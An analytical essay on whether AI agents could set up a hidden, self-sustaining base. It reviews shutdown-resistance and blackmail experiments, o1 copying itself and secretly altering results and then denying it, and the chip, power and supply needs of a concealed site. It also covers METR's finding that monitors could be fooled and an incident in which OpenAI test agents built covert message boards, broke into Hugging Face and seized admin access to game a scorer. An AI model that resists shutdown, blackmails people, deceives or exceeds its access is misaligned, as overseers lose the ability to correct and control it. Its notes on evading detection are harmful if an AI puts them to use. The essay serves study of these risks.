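Researchers can now give an AI agent a job, tell it to stop partway through, and see what it does. In the best-known experiments, by the independent group Palisade Research, agents worked through a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. An agent counted as resisting if it managed to keep solving problems anyway, for example by disabling the script. In the first trials, according to Chin, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one.

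Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade then tested 13 models. Thorstad reports that three of the most capable (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Even when told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2% of runs.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, suspected that ambiguous instructions, rather than self-preservation, explained this behaviour. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with conflicting instructions to finish the maths and to accept shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. It also often included the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real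 puzzle.

They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance. These were the results for Gemini, with 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority over the maths, and how to comply | 100% |
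| Same, but also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative, because a strong drive to survive should have shown up when Gemini learned that its replacement was ready, or when it had no work left to protect. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found the same pattern in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. They don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but think this test is too noisy to reveal one.

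A commenter on the post replied that this is instrumental reasoning. In the commenter's view, the model resists because shutdown would stop it from doing its job, and a clear instruction overrides this only because the model currently gives following instructions higher priority. On this view, developers can patch the bad behaviours they think of, but they won't think of them all. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that if people can set an AI's priorities in plain language, much of the problem becomes easier to solve. The two agreed about most of the facts and disagreed mainly about whether an AI that concludes anew in each session that staying on is useful poses about the same risk as one with a lasting goal of its own.

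### The 2026 results

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) addressed another ambiguity: an agent may not know who is asking it to stop. A "stop now" message could come from the operator or from somebody trying to sabotage the work. They took recordings of agents doing software tasks, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and let the agent check a digital signature to confirm the request was genuine. They tested seven models on 150 tasks and recorded sessions, with six different requests at ten points in each, for 63,000 trials.

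With the signature check available, agents rarely failed to stop, with overall rates of 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of benchmark tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Without it, most models did considerably worse. The figures below are for the harder benchmark, and the last column shows how often each model obeyed a fake request that the researchers planted in a file or database.

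| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

How often a model keeps going after being told to stop can mislead on its own. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, kept going in almost a quarter of trials without the identity check, but it was also very hard to fool. Once it could tell who was asking, it stopped every time on this benchmark. Gemini looks obedient, but it would stop for almost anyone.

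In the sessions from real developers, about 61% of the failures to stop came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so suspicion doesn't explain everything. Some agents said that the task came first, or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi was told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, Kimi took this as a reason to hurry and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the benchmarks, most of the agents that failed to stop carried on working without refusing.

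These rates are probably a better guide to ordinary use than Palisade's, since the tasks are more varied and the developer sessions look more realistic. (Two other AI models rated how likely each transcript was to be a test, and they gave the sessions about the same score as real use.) But Biyani and colleagues looked only at how agents respond to a request that has already arrived, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. The agents were also pursuing goals they had been given for the task, so the results don't show how an AI would behave if it had picked up a misaligned goal in training.

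### Resistance without a task to finish

Chin describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful options, and said they had not seen anything like this in real use.

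In one variation of the experiment, the model had no particular goal, and its replacement would have had the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted in a comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. Wanting to finish a task doesn't easily explain this. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be a mistake. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of the set-up.

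This is some of the best evidence that resistance can go beyond the job at hand, but it comes from older models in a contrived situation. Chin reports that Anthropic has since cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one test by training models on AI safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, and that recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Anthropic's researchers have also found other kinds of misbehaviour in high-stakes tests, including agents secretly tampering with code, so reducing blackmail may not remove the underlying cause.

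### Making copies

An AI that wanted to survive might also copy itself, as Karnofsky's lone AI does. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 for this behavior in 2024. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests in which it had a strongly worded goal and learned from messages that another model would replace it.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether agents would make too many copies of themselves under the pressures of a normal job, without being told to replicate. They put 21 models in charge of services on a realistic computer cluster. In one task, the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose, and could do so by starting more copies of its own service. Each model had ten attempts.

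Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b both solved the problem every time. Over the ten attempts, Claude made 20 copies and never made more than the task required, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded the requirement every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency to replicate uncontrollably. Models that reasoned before acting were usually less prone to excessive copying. Qwen3-32b made too many copies in 80% of attempts with reasoning on and in all of them with reasoning off.

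"Uncontrolled" seems too strong a word for the copying in this task. Adding copies is a standard way to handle heavy traffic, and the agents were supposed to do it. An agent that starts six copies when two would do is wasting money, but it isn't necessarily trying to survive. Zhang and colleagues say that survival pressure can trigger aggressive replication, but all four models they compared made fewer copies when the traffic task included a shutdown threat. The study is better evidence that some agents are careless with resources than that they seek to preserve themselves. Whether a model could copy itself to machines nobody gave it access to is a separate question.

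### Protecting a goal from changes

Omohundro's list included protecting a goal from changes as well as staying switched on. Apollo's tests of o1 are also relevant to this. Chin reports that when o1's assigned goal conflicted with what the user wanted, it secretly altered its results to suit that goal in 19% of tests. When asked about this, it denied the action or gave a different explanation 99% of the time. Without the strongly worded instructions, o1 misbehaved much less often but didn't stop entirely.

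In those tests, o1 was defending a goal somebody had just given it. A model might also try to defend aims it had picked up in training. Since further training would change its weights, it might behave differently during training to influence what it becomes. For example, if it believes one answer is right but expects training to reward another, it could give the rewarded answer so that training is less likely to change it.

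An agent that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems benefits within the session, whereas a model that acted to protect its aims from training would benefit only later, through what it or its successors went on to do. This is much closer to the kind of long-term aim that would make a secure base useful. Good aims would be only partly reassuring, because a model that resists changes to its goals will also resist having its mistakes corrected.

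### Finishing a task and seeking lasting power

Most of the experimental evidence is about agents that keep working when they should stop. Such an agent can do real damage if it is deleting the wrong files, but its motive to resist shutdown normally ends with the task. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, for example, accepted shutdown after finishing their maths. An agent with an hour of work left has no use for a warehouse full of servers, and acquiring one would take far longer than the task.

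An AI would have reason to seek a base if it cared about outcomes months or years away. This could happen if training gave it a lasting aim. The experiments in which models resorted to blackmail without being assigned a goal hint at this but do not establish it. It could also happen without a hidden aim, if somebody gave the AI a long enough job. An agent told to solve ten maths problems and one told to maximise a fund's returns over ten years both have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would stop them finishing the task. But the second agent also has ten years in which money, computing power and a safe place to run would be useful.

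## The computing, power and supplies a base would need

An AI managing a fund for ten years might need only a few copies of itself, which could run on a rack or two of servers. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario, which rival humanity in numbers, would need millions of chips. The size of a base affects how much electricity it uses, how easily people could spot it, and how much it depends on outsiders for repairs and spare parts.

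### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a short calculation in a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He took the inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. Her report used estimates of the human brain's computing power, among other "biological anchors", to work out roughly how much computing a human-level AI would need. Karnofsky assumed that training one would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP/s. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second.) The computing that went into training could then run a copy for

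10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky compares this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. His running cost is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, which on its own makes the copies ten times as numerous. However, he says the total would be even higher on her central assumptions, which have human-level AI arriving later.

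He was guessing at a model that might exist in about 2036. The models of 2026 took far less computing to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

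With 10^26 instead of 10^30, and the same computation per second for each copy, one copy could run for 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years. Equivalently, 32,000 copies could work for a year, which seems closer to the workforce of a large company than to a rival civilisation.

But neither number is a good guide to how many copies could run. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, Karnofsky's formula would give a tenth as many copies, even though the world would have just as many chips and more people could afford to train the model. The formula also counts only the computing used in one training run, whereas AI companies have a lot of other hardware for serving customers.

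The estimate of the computing needed to run an AI is also uncertain, because 10^14 is a guess based on brains rather than a measurement of any AI. Counting only arithmetic leaves out much of what limits a chip when it runs agents. The chip also has to hold the model's weights and a record of each agent's work in memory, move data, and exchange results with neighbouring chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore proposes an index that includes memory and communication between chips. ("Inference" means running a model, as opposed to training it.) The choice of measure matters a lot, since Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year.

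### From agents to chips to megawatts

A better approach is to start from the hardware. Li and Bye (2026) do this for the whole world in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. AI chips need a type of fast memory that is in short supply, so they used projected shipments of it from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips factories could make. They then multiplied this estimate by the number of agents each chip could run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model, which is close to what Karnofsky means by a copy.

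By one estimate, these chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could support about 1.9 billion.

Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark that used recordings of real coding sessions. NVIDIA's GB300 ran 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents at once per chip, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. A chip can run so many because the agents share one set of weights and each uses little computing while it waits for a tool to finish.

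If Li and Bye relied on a similar figure, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips of the GB300's class. For the most capable models, they estimate that the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people on forty-hour weeks, so that is 33 million to 167 million agents, or roughly one to five per chip.

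Suppose a base wanted to run a million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro:

1. **Chips:** 1,000,000 ÷ 57.5 is about 17,400 GB300s.
2. **Power:** at 2 kilowatts per chip, 17,400 chips draw about 35 megawatts (MW).

The first step assumes that the base uses its chips efficiently. The benchmark keeps the chips under sustained load, with software tuned for the job, and requires the agents to run at commercially acceptable speeds. A base that got half as much work out of each chip would need 35,000 chips and 70 MW.

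The figure of 2 kilowatts per chip is a rough estimate that includes the chip's share of the other equipment. The benchmark's energy result, 61,400 agents per megawatt, implies just under 1 kilowatt per chip, but it probably leaves out cooling and other parts of the site. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a real test cluster with more than 1,000 chips of various kinds running on about 2 MW, or at most 2 kilowatts per chip. A site with inefficient cooling could need more.

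If each chip can run one to five agents using a top model, a million agents would need 200,000 to a million chips and 400 MW to 2 gigawatts (GW) of power. The table applies the same figures to sites of different sizes, assuming all the chips are GB300s. The sizes are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Site | Chips | Power | Agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agents using a top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
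| One rack | 72 | 0.14 MW | 4,100 | 72–360 |
| Small rented cluster | 1,000 | 2 MW | 57,500 | 1,000–5,000 |
| Ordinary data centre | 15,000 | 30 MW | 860,000 | 15,000–75,000 |
| One of the largest AI sites | 500,000 | 1 GW | 29 million | 500,000–2.5 million |

Karnofsky's 300 million copies would need about 5.2 million chips and 10 GW even with the model that needs less computing. With a top model they would need 60 million to 300 million chips, roughly two to nine times as many as the world is likely to make from 2025 through 2027. No hidden site could run that many copies on present hardware. The AIs would already have to be running on much of the world's computing, as they are in the version of his story with many AIs.

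These figures will soon be out of date. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that the company's new Vera Rubin system does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. NVIDIA's results on an industry benchmark in November showed a smaller gain of more than tenfold over the previous generation (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). If a tenfold gain carried over to the example above, a million agents would need 3.5 MW instead of 35 MW.

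A count of agents also doesn't measure how capable they are, and Karnofsky's copies were supposed to match well-paid professionals. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee when given real tasks from its own work. Li and Bye note, however, that agents can work much faster than people, although the quality varies.

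### What would give a base away

Electricity is probably the hardest thing for a large base to conceal. An average American home draws a little over 1 kilowatt, so a single rack uses as much as a hundred or so homes, which is unremarkable for a business. A 2 MW cluster uses about as much as a hospital or a mid-sized factory. A 35 MW base uses as much as about 30,000 homes, and an electricity company would normally have to plan for a customer of that size, perhaps by building a substation. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and nobody can take that much from a grid without the operator knowing.

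Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could keep a huge population in a small space, "potentially underground", and space isn't the main constraint, since the 17,400 chips in the example would fill about 240 racks, which would fit in a warehouse. But even an underground base would need a heavy power connection and large cooling equipment to release 35 MW of heat into the air or water. Researchers already estimate the power use of the biggest AI sites from satellite pictures of their cooling equipment. Almost nothing in such pictures would reveal a single rack in an office building.

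Buying chips leaves a different kind of trail. Epoch says chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand exceeds supply. At an assumed $40,000 each, 17,400 chips would cost about $700 million. Large purchases aren't always discovered immediately. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At the same assumed price, that would be about 75,000 chips, enough for more than four million agents on the cheaper model. The smuggling got past export controls but showed up in public records, where outside researchers could find it.

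All these clues can reveal a data centre, but they don't show who controls it. The base in the example would have only about one in every 1,900 of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate. Its appearance from above and its electricity bills would be normal for a data centre of its size. Its share of the world's chips is also likely to shrink, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. They also estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so a very large site would probably attract more attention in other countries.

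An AI that took over machines inside its own developer's data centre would avoid most of these clues, because the power, chips and cooling would already be there for a legitimate purpose. To detect the takeover, people would have to notice that the machines were doing something other than their assigned work.

Investigators would learn more from physical signs in Karnofsky's cautious world, where people restrict advanced AI to a small share of computing power, because inspectors could ask why any large cluster existed. But backslashN worries that Kaplan's figure undermines proposals for international agreements that depend on monitoring big clusters, since smaller ones may be enough to train a powerful model. Rough arithmetic supports this concern. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations per second, a cluster of 1,000 could do 10^26 operations in a little over three years, and the 17,400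 chips in the example could do it in about two months. So a base large enough to run a million agents on a model that needs little computing power might also be large enough to train a successor, given the data and know-how.

### Repairs, spare parts and money

Even a base that nobody notices or attacks will break down eventually. If a tenth of its working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in about six and a half years, or about three years if a fifth failed each year. The power supplies, network equipment and cooling pumps that the chips share may be a weaker point than the chips themselves, because one broken pump can stop a whole row of working machines.

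One objection to the whole headquarters argument is that people run the power stations, spare-parts supply and chip factories that AIs depend on, so AIs that turned against people would be cutting off their own supplies. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* (2026) makes a version of this point. It argues that an AI which harms the people who maintain its hardware undermines its own survival, and that current systems, however capable, are held back by "their need for human hands".

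How serious the objection is depends on whether the base can still trade. A base that looks like an ordinary company can buy whatever other companies buy. Technicians will replace its pumps because that is their job, and the power company will supply it as long as it pays. None of them has to know that an AI makes the decisions. (Whether an AI could keep up such an arrangement, by renting servers through other people for instance, is a separate question.)

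Electricity for the million-agent base would cost about $25 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Replacing a tenth of the chips would cost about $70 million. These sums are large for a new company with no customers but small for the AI industry. Epoch estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

The base would therefore need a good income, and the same growth in computing that helps it blend in could make money harder to earn. If hundreds of millions of other agents are for hire, the base's agents will have a lot of competition. Li and Bye say the main uncertainty about the AI industry's future revenue is whether demand will keep up or there will be a glut of agents. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has already dropped faster than that of any other transformative technology in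 history. Karnofsky's single AI, in a world with very few others, would earn money much more easily because it could sell skills that hardly anyone else offered.

### A base that is cut off

A base that couldn't trade would be in a much worse position, because it would have to rely on what it had stored and what it could make. It might lose trade because people found it and stopped dealing with it, or because a disaster wrecked the economy it depended on.

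A base might get by for a while on stockpiled chips and pumps, and it could shut down most of its agents to save power. It would also have to generate its own electricity. Generators need regular deliveries of fuel. Solar panels would avoid this, but supplying 35 MW around the clock would take roughly three square kilometres of them, plus a great many batteries for the nights. Anyone looking at satellite pictures would see the panels, so making a base less dependent on the outside world also tends to make it easier to find.

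The base would also need workers, though a site of this size might get by with a few dozen technicians and electricians. If some people were willing to stay and work there, the base could keep going until it ran out of parts it couldn't make. Advanced chips would be among the first of these, because making them takes some of the most complicated factories in existence.

How long a base must last depends on what it is for. If an AI needs a protected site for six months to finish some project, a warehouse of spare parts could be enough. If it intends to outlast humanity, any stockpile would eventually run out, so the base needs its own industrial economy to replace everything it uses.

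### What AIs would have to do without people

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The definition covers the AIs, their chips and power supply, and the factories and robots that produce and maintain this equipment.

The AIs would first have to keep their power supply and computers running. Assuming hardware much like today's, they would need to operate large numbers of robots to maintain the power plants, power lines, data centres and the robots themselves. They would also have to make replacements, since everything eventually wears out.

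To grow, they could first make their software more efficient, for instance by training smaller models to do the same work. That would fit more copies onto the hardware they already had. Once they ran out of such improvements, they would need more hardware. They would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build facilities and new power sources. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, deal with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

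In January 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She expects companies to automate chip-making and the rest of the supply chain quickly once AI can do the work, because that would be faster and cheaper. However, AIs might be capable of running a power grid through robots that people had never built, in which case they would struggle when the grid started to fail.

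Cotra's milestone is much harder to reach than a secure base. She says AIs might take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. She treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for a narrower outcome, in which AIs kill everyone and survive. For now, the need for supplies is a strong reason to doubt that outcome, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an AI could keep a base running by buying electricity and replacement chips like any other business.

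### How close the robots are

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thinks Cotra's forecast is much too early. Lee gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

They agree that humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra believes manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of them, and she thinks they are limited mainly by the AI that controls them. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots far more useful. Google DeepMind has shown robots that cope with small changes in their surroundings, and she expects this technology to improve in the next couple of years.

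Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. Robots can dance, but picking something up without crushing it is hard for them because it takes exactly the right amount of force. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised an argument she attributes to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that we don't have the sensors to record the signals people use when they handle things. But robots might be able to use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of their cameras.

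Durability may be a bigger obstacle. A human body can work for decades in many environments. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor has worn out won't be profitable. The problem would be worse for an isolated base, which would need other robots to make the repairs and a factory to supply the motors.

Lee also draws on his reporting from six years before the debate, when he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Self-driving taxis have also needed years of work to get from software that handles 99% of situations to software that is good enough to scale up.

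If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so her ten-year forecast is possible at this pace if the robots are good enough and last. Lee talks about 100 million or a billion robots, which would take longer. He also doubts that the doubling has properly begun, because he thinks it should start from a robot that can do what a person can.

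### Know-how, and the people who would still be needed

Some of the knowledge that keeps industry going isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the chip factories working again. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. AIs that inherited the factories could have the same problem.

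Cotra replies that companies may have trained AIs to do these specialists' jobs by then, since AI developers want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, can supply. Or, she says, the AIs may be good enough at learning to work out how to do the jobs from textbooks and experiments, though they would do them badly at first. Lee agrees that building more chip factories would be profitable but isn't sure that automating them would help much. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work and that the remaining people are largely there to fix breakdowns.

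Lee expects this pattern across the economy. He thinks it will often be cheaper to have a specialised robot do 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Those people would be spread all over the world. If a factory needs something from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. Lee therefore treats purchases of humanoid robots as an early warning. If robotics advances quickly but companies still buy few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people remain hard to replace.

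Cotra doesn't think self-sufficiency has to depend on robots like these, because very advanced AIs might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She isn't confident that this is very unlikely. Lee doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it could require a new approach that would take decades to develop. Progress in today's robot factories won't settle their disagreement about how fast a system much smarter than any person could invent radically new technology.

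AIs could also stop needing human expertise long before they stop needing human physical labor. Cotra describes people without specialist training wearing earpieces and head-mounted cameras and doing physical work under an AI's instructions. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, provided people accepted it, and he hopes they wouldn't.

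Cotra and Lee disagree most about how many people it would take to sustain the AIs. Cotra thinks it plausible that millions of robots could need only thousands of people to help them. Lee puts the number much higher, possibly in the tens of millions. Cotra also guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and she would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes. If it fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, AIs could survive with the help of a small group that cooperated willingly or was forced to.

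## Whether an AI could take over computers inside the company that runs it

The company that develops an AI already has nearly everything a base would need, from chips and power to technicians. The AI's weights are already on its servers, so nobody has to copy them there. The company's AI agents also have wide permissions because they couldn't do much engineering without them. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AIs now write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. (He used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit.) An agent doing this work routinely starts programs on the company's machines, alongside many other agents doing the same.

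Karnofsky gives the example of a base hidden on a company's own servers, which wouldn't need many machines. A thousand agents would need between 200 and 1,000 chips, using the earlier rough figure of one to five agents per chip for a top model. If they took these from a site with 500,000 chips, the company would still have at least 99.8% of its capacity.

An AI that took over computers inside the company would be using machines owned by the people most entitled to switch it off. The company can inspect any of its machines without a court order, and because chips are scarce, it has a commercial reason to find out what is using them. At first, only secrecy would protect the AI's base. Whether the base could last depends on how long AI agents could hide an unauthorised project from the company, and on what they could do once somebody found it.

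### METR's assessment of four companies

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models and is funded by donations, investigated this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The companies also shared non-public information about what their models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was improving.

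Most outside assessments cover a single model at the time of its release. METR instead assessed each company's use of AI as a whole. This suits the question better because the AI that takes over a company's servers could be one the company never releases.

METR sorted its evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity.

**Means.** METR assessed agents' capabilities using six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions, all of which an AI would rely on heavily to maintain a hidden base.

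**Motive.** METR collected incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies, and its own tests, in which agents sometimes cheated. It rated them by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its instructions and how much it did to conceal this. On hard tasks, agents "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete the task or appear to, and some of these actions were egregious. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, presumably including the blackmail experiments described earlier.

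The most advanced models needed to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so software that read their reasoning had a good chance of catching a plot. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied. As an experiment, a METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thinks this would have been very hard for the models of the time, because the researcher could plan in private, while a model had to plan in writing that a monitor could read. If the monitors had covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

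METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not hide one of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This is fairly reassuring about what would happen once a company was searching. But companies don't usually investigate actively until something has visibly gone wrong, so a small deployment that caused no trouble might last a long time, even if its agents couldn't withstand a serious search.

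METR acknowledges that it made compromises in the assessment. Any company could drop out silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it considered the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but if these compromises biased the report, they probably made the companies look safer than they were.

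A bigger problem is that the assessment is already old. The OpenAI model behind the most serious incident of the year was still in training in May and June, and models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

METR's smaller reviews can't replace it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's own internal report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

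### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research computers. Most of the activity came from agents running an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

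The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks may be impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

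OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and read transcripts of the agents' work.

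The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way, so they started looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. Early reports mistakenly said that they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flag. Many agents kept going for days after they had the right answer, which didn't improve their scores.

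OpenAI's two accounts give the main dates:

- **12 May:** An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others start leaving notes too, and a message board develops.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert leads staff to the board again. The on-call team advises that there is no need to stop the test.
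- **4–5 July:** The agents' activity crashes the internal service that hosts the board. OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' access.
- **8 July:** With testing under way again, agents set up a new board.
- **10–13 July:** Agents find login details for Hugging Face and break in. They run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.
- **19 July:** Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. An alert the same day triggers a full investigation.

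In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI staff shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had been using for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI then began rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every job using that family of models, and they had locked away the weights. On 29 July, they found one more version of the model still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

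### Whether the agents held a base

The agents met the condition for control of some machines, at least briefly, because as administrators of a research cluster they could decide what ran on it.

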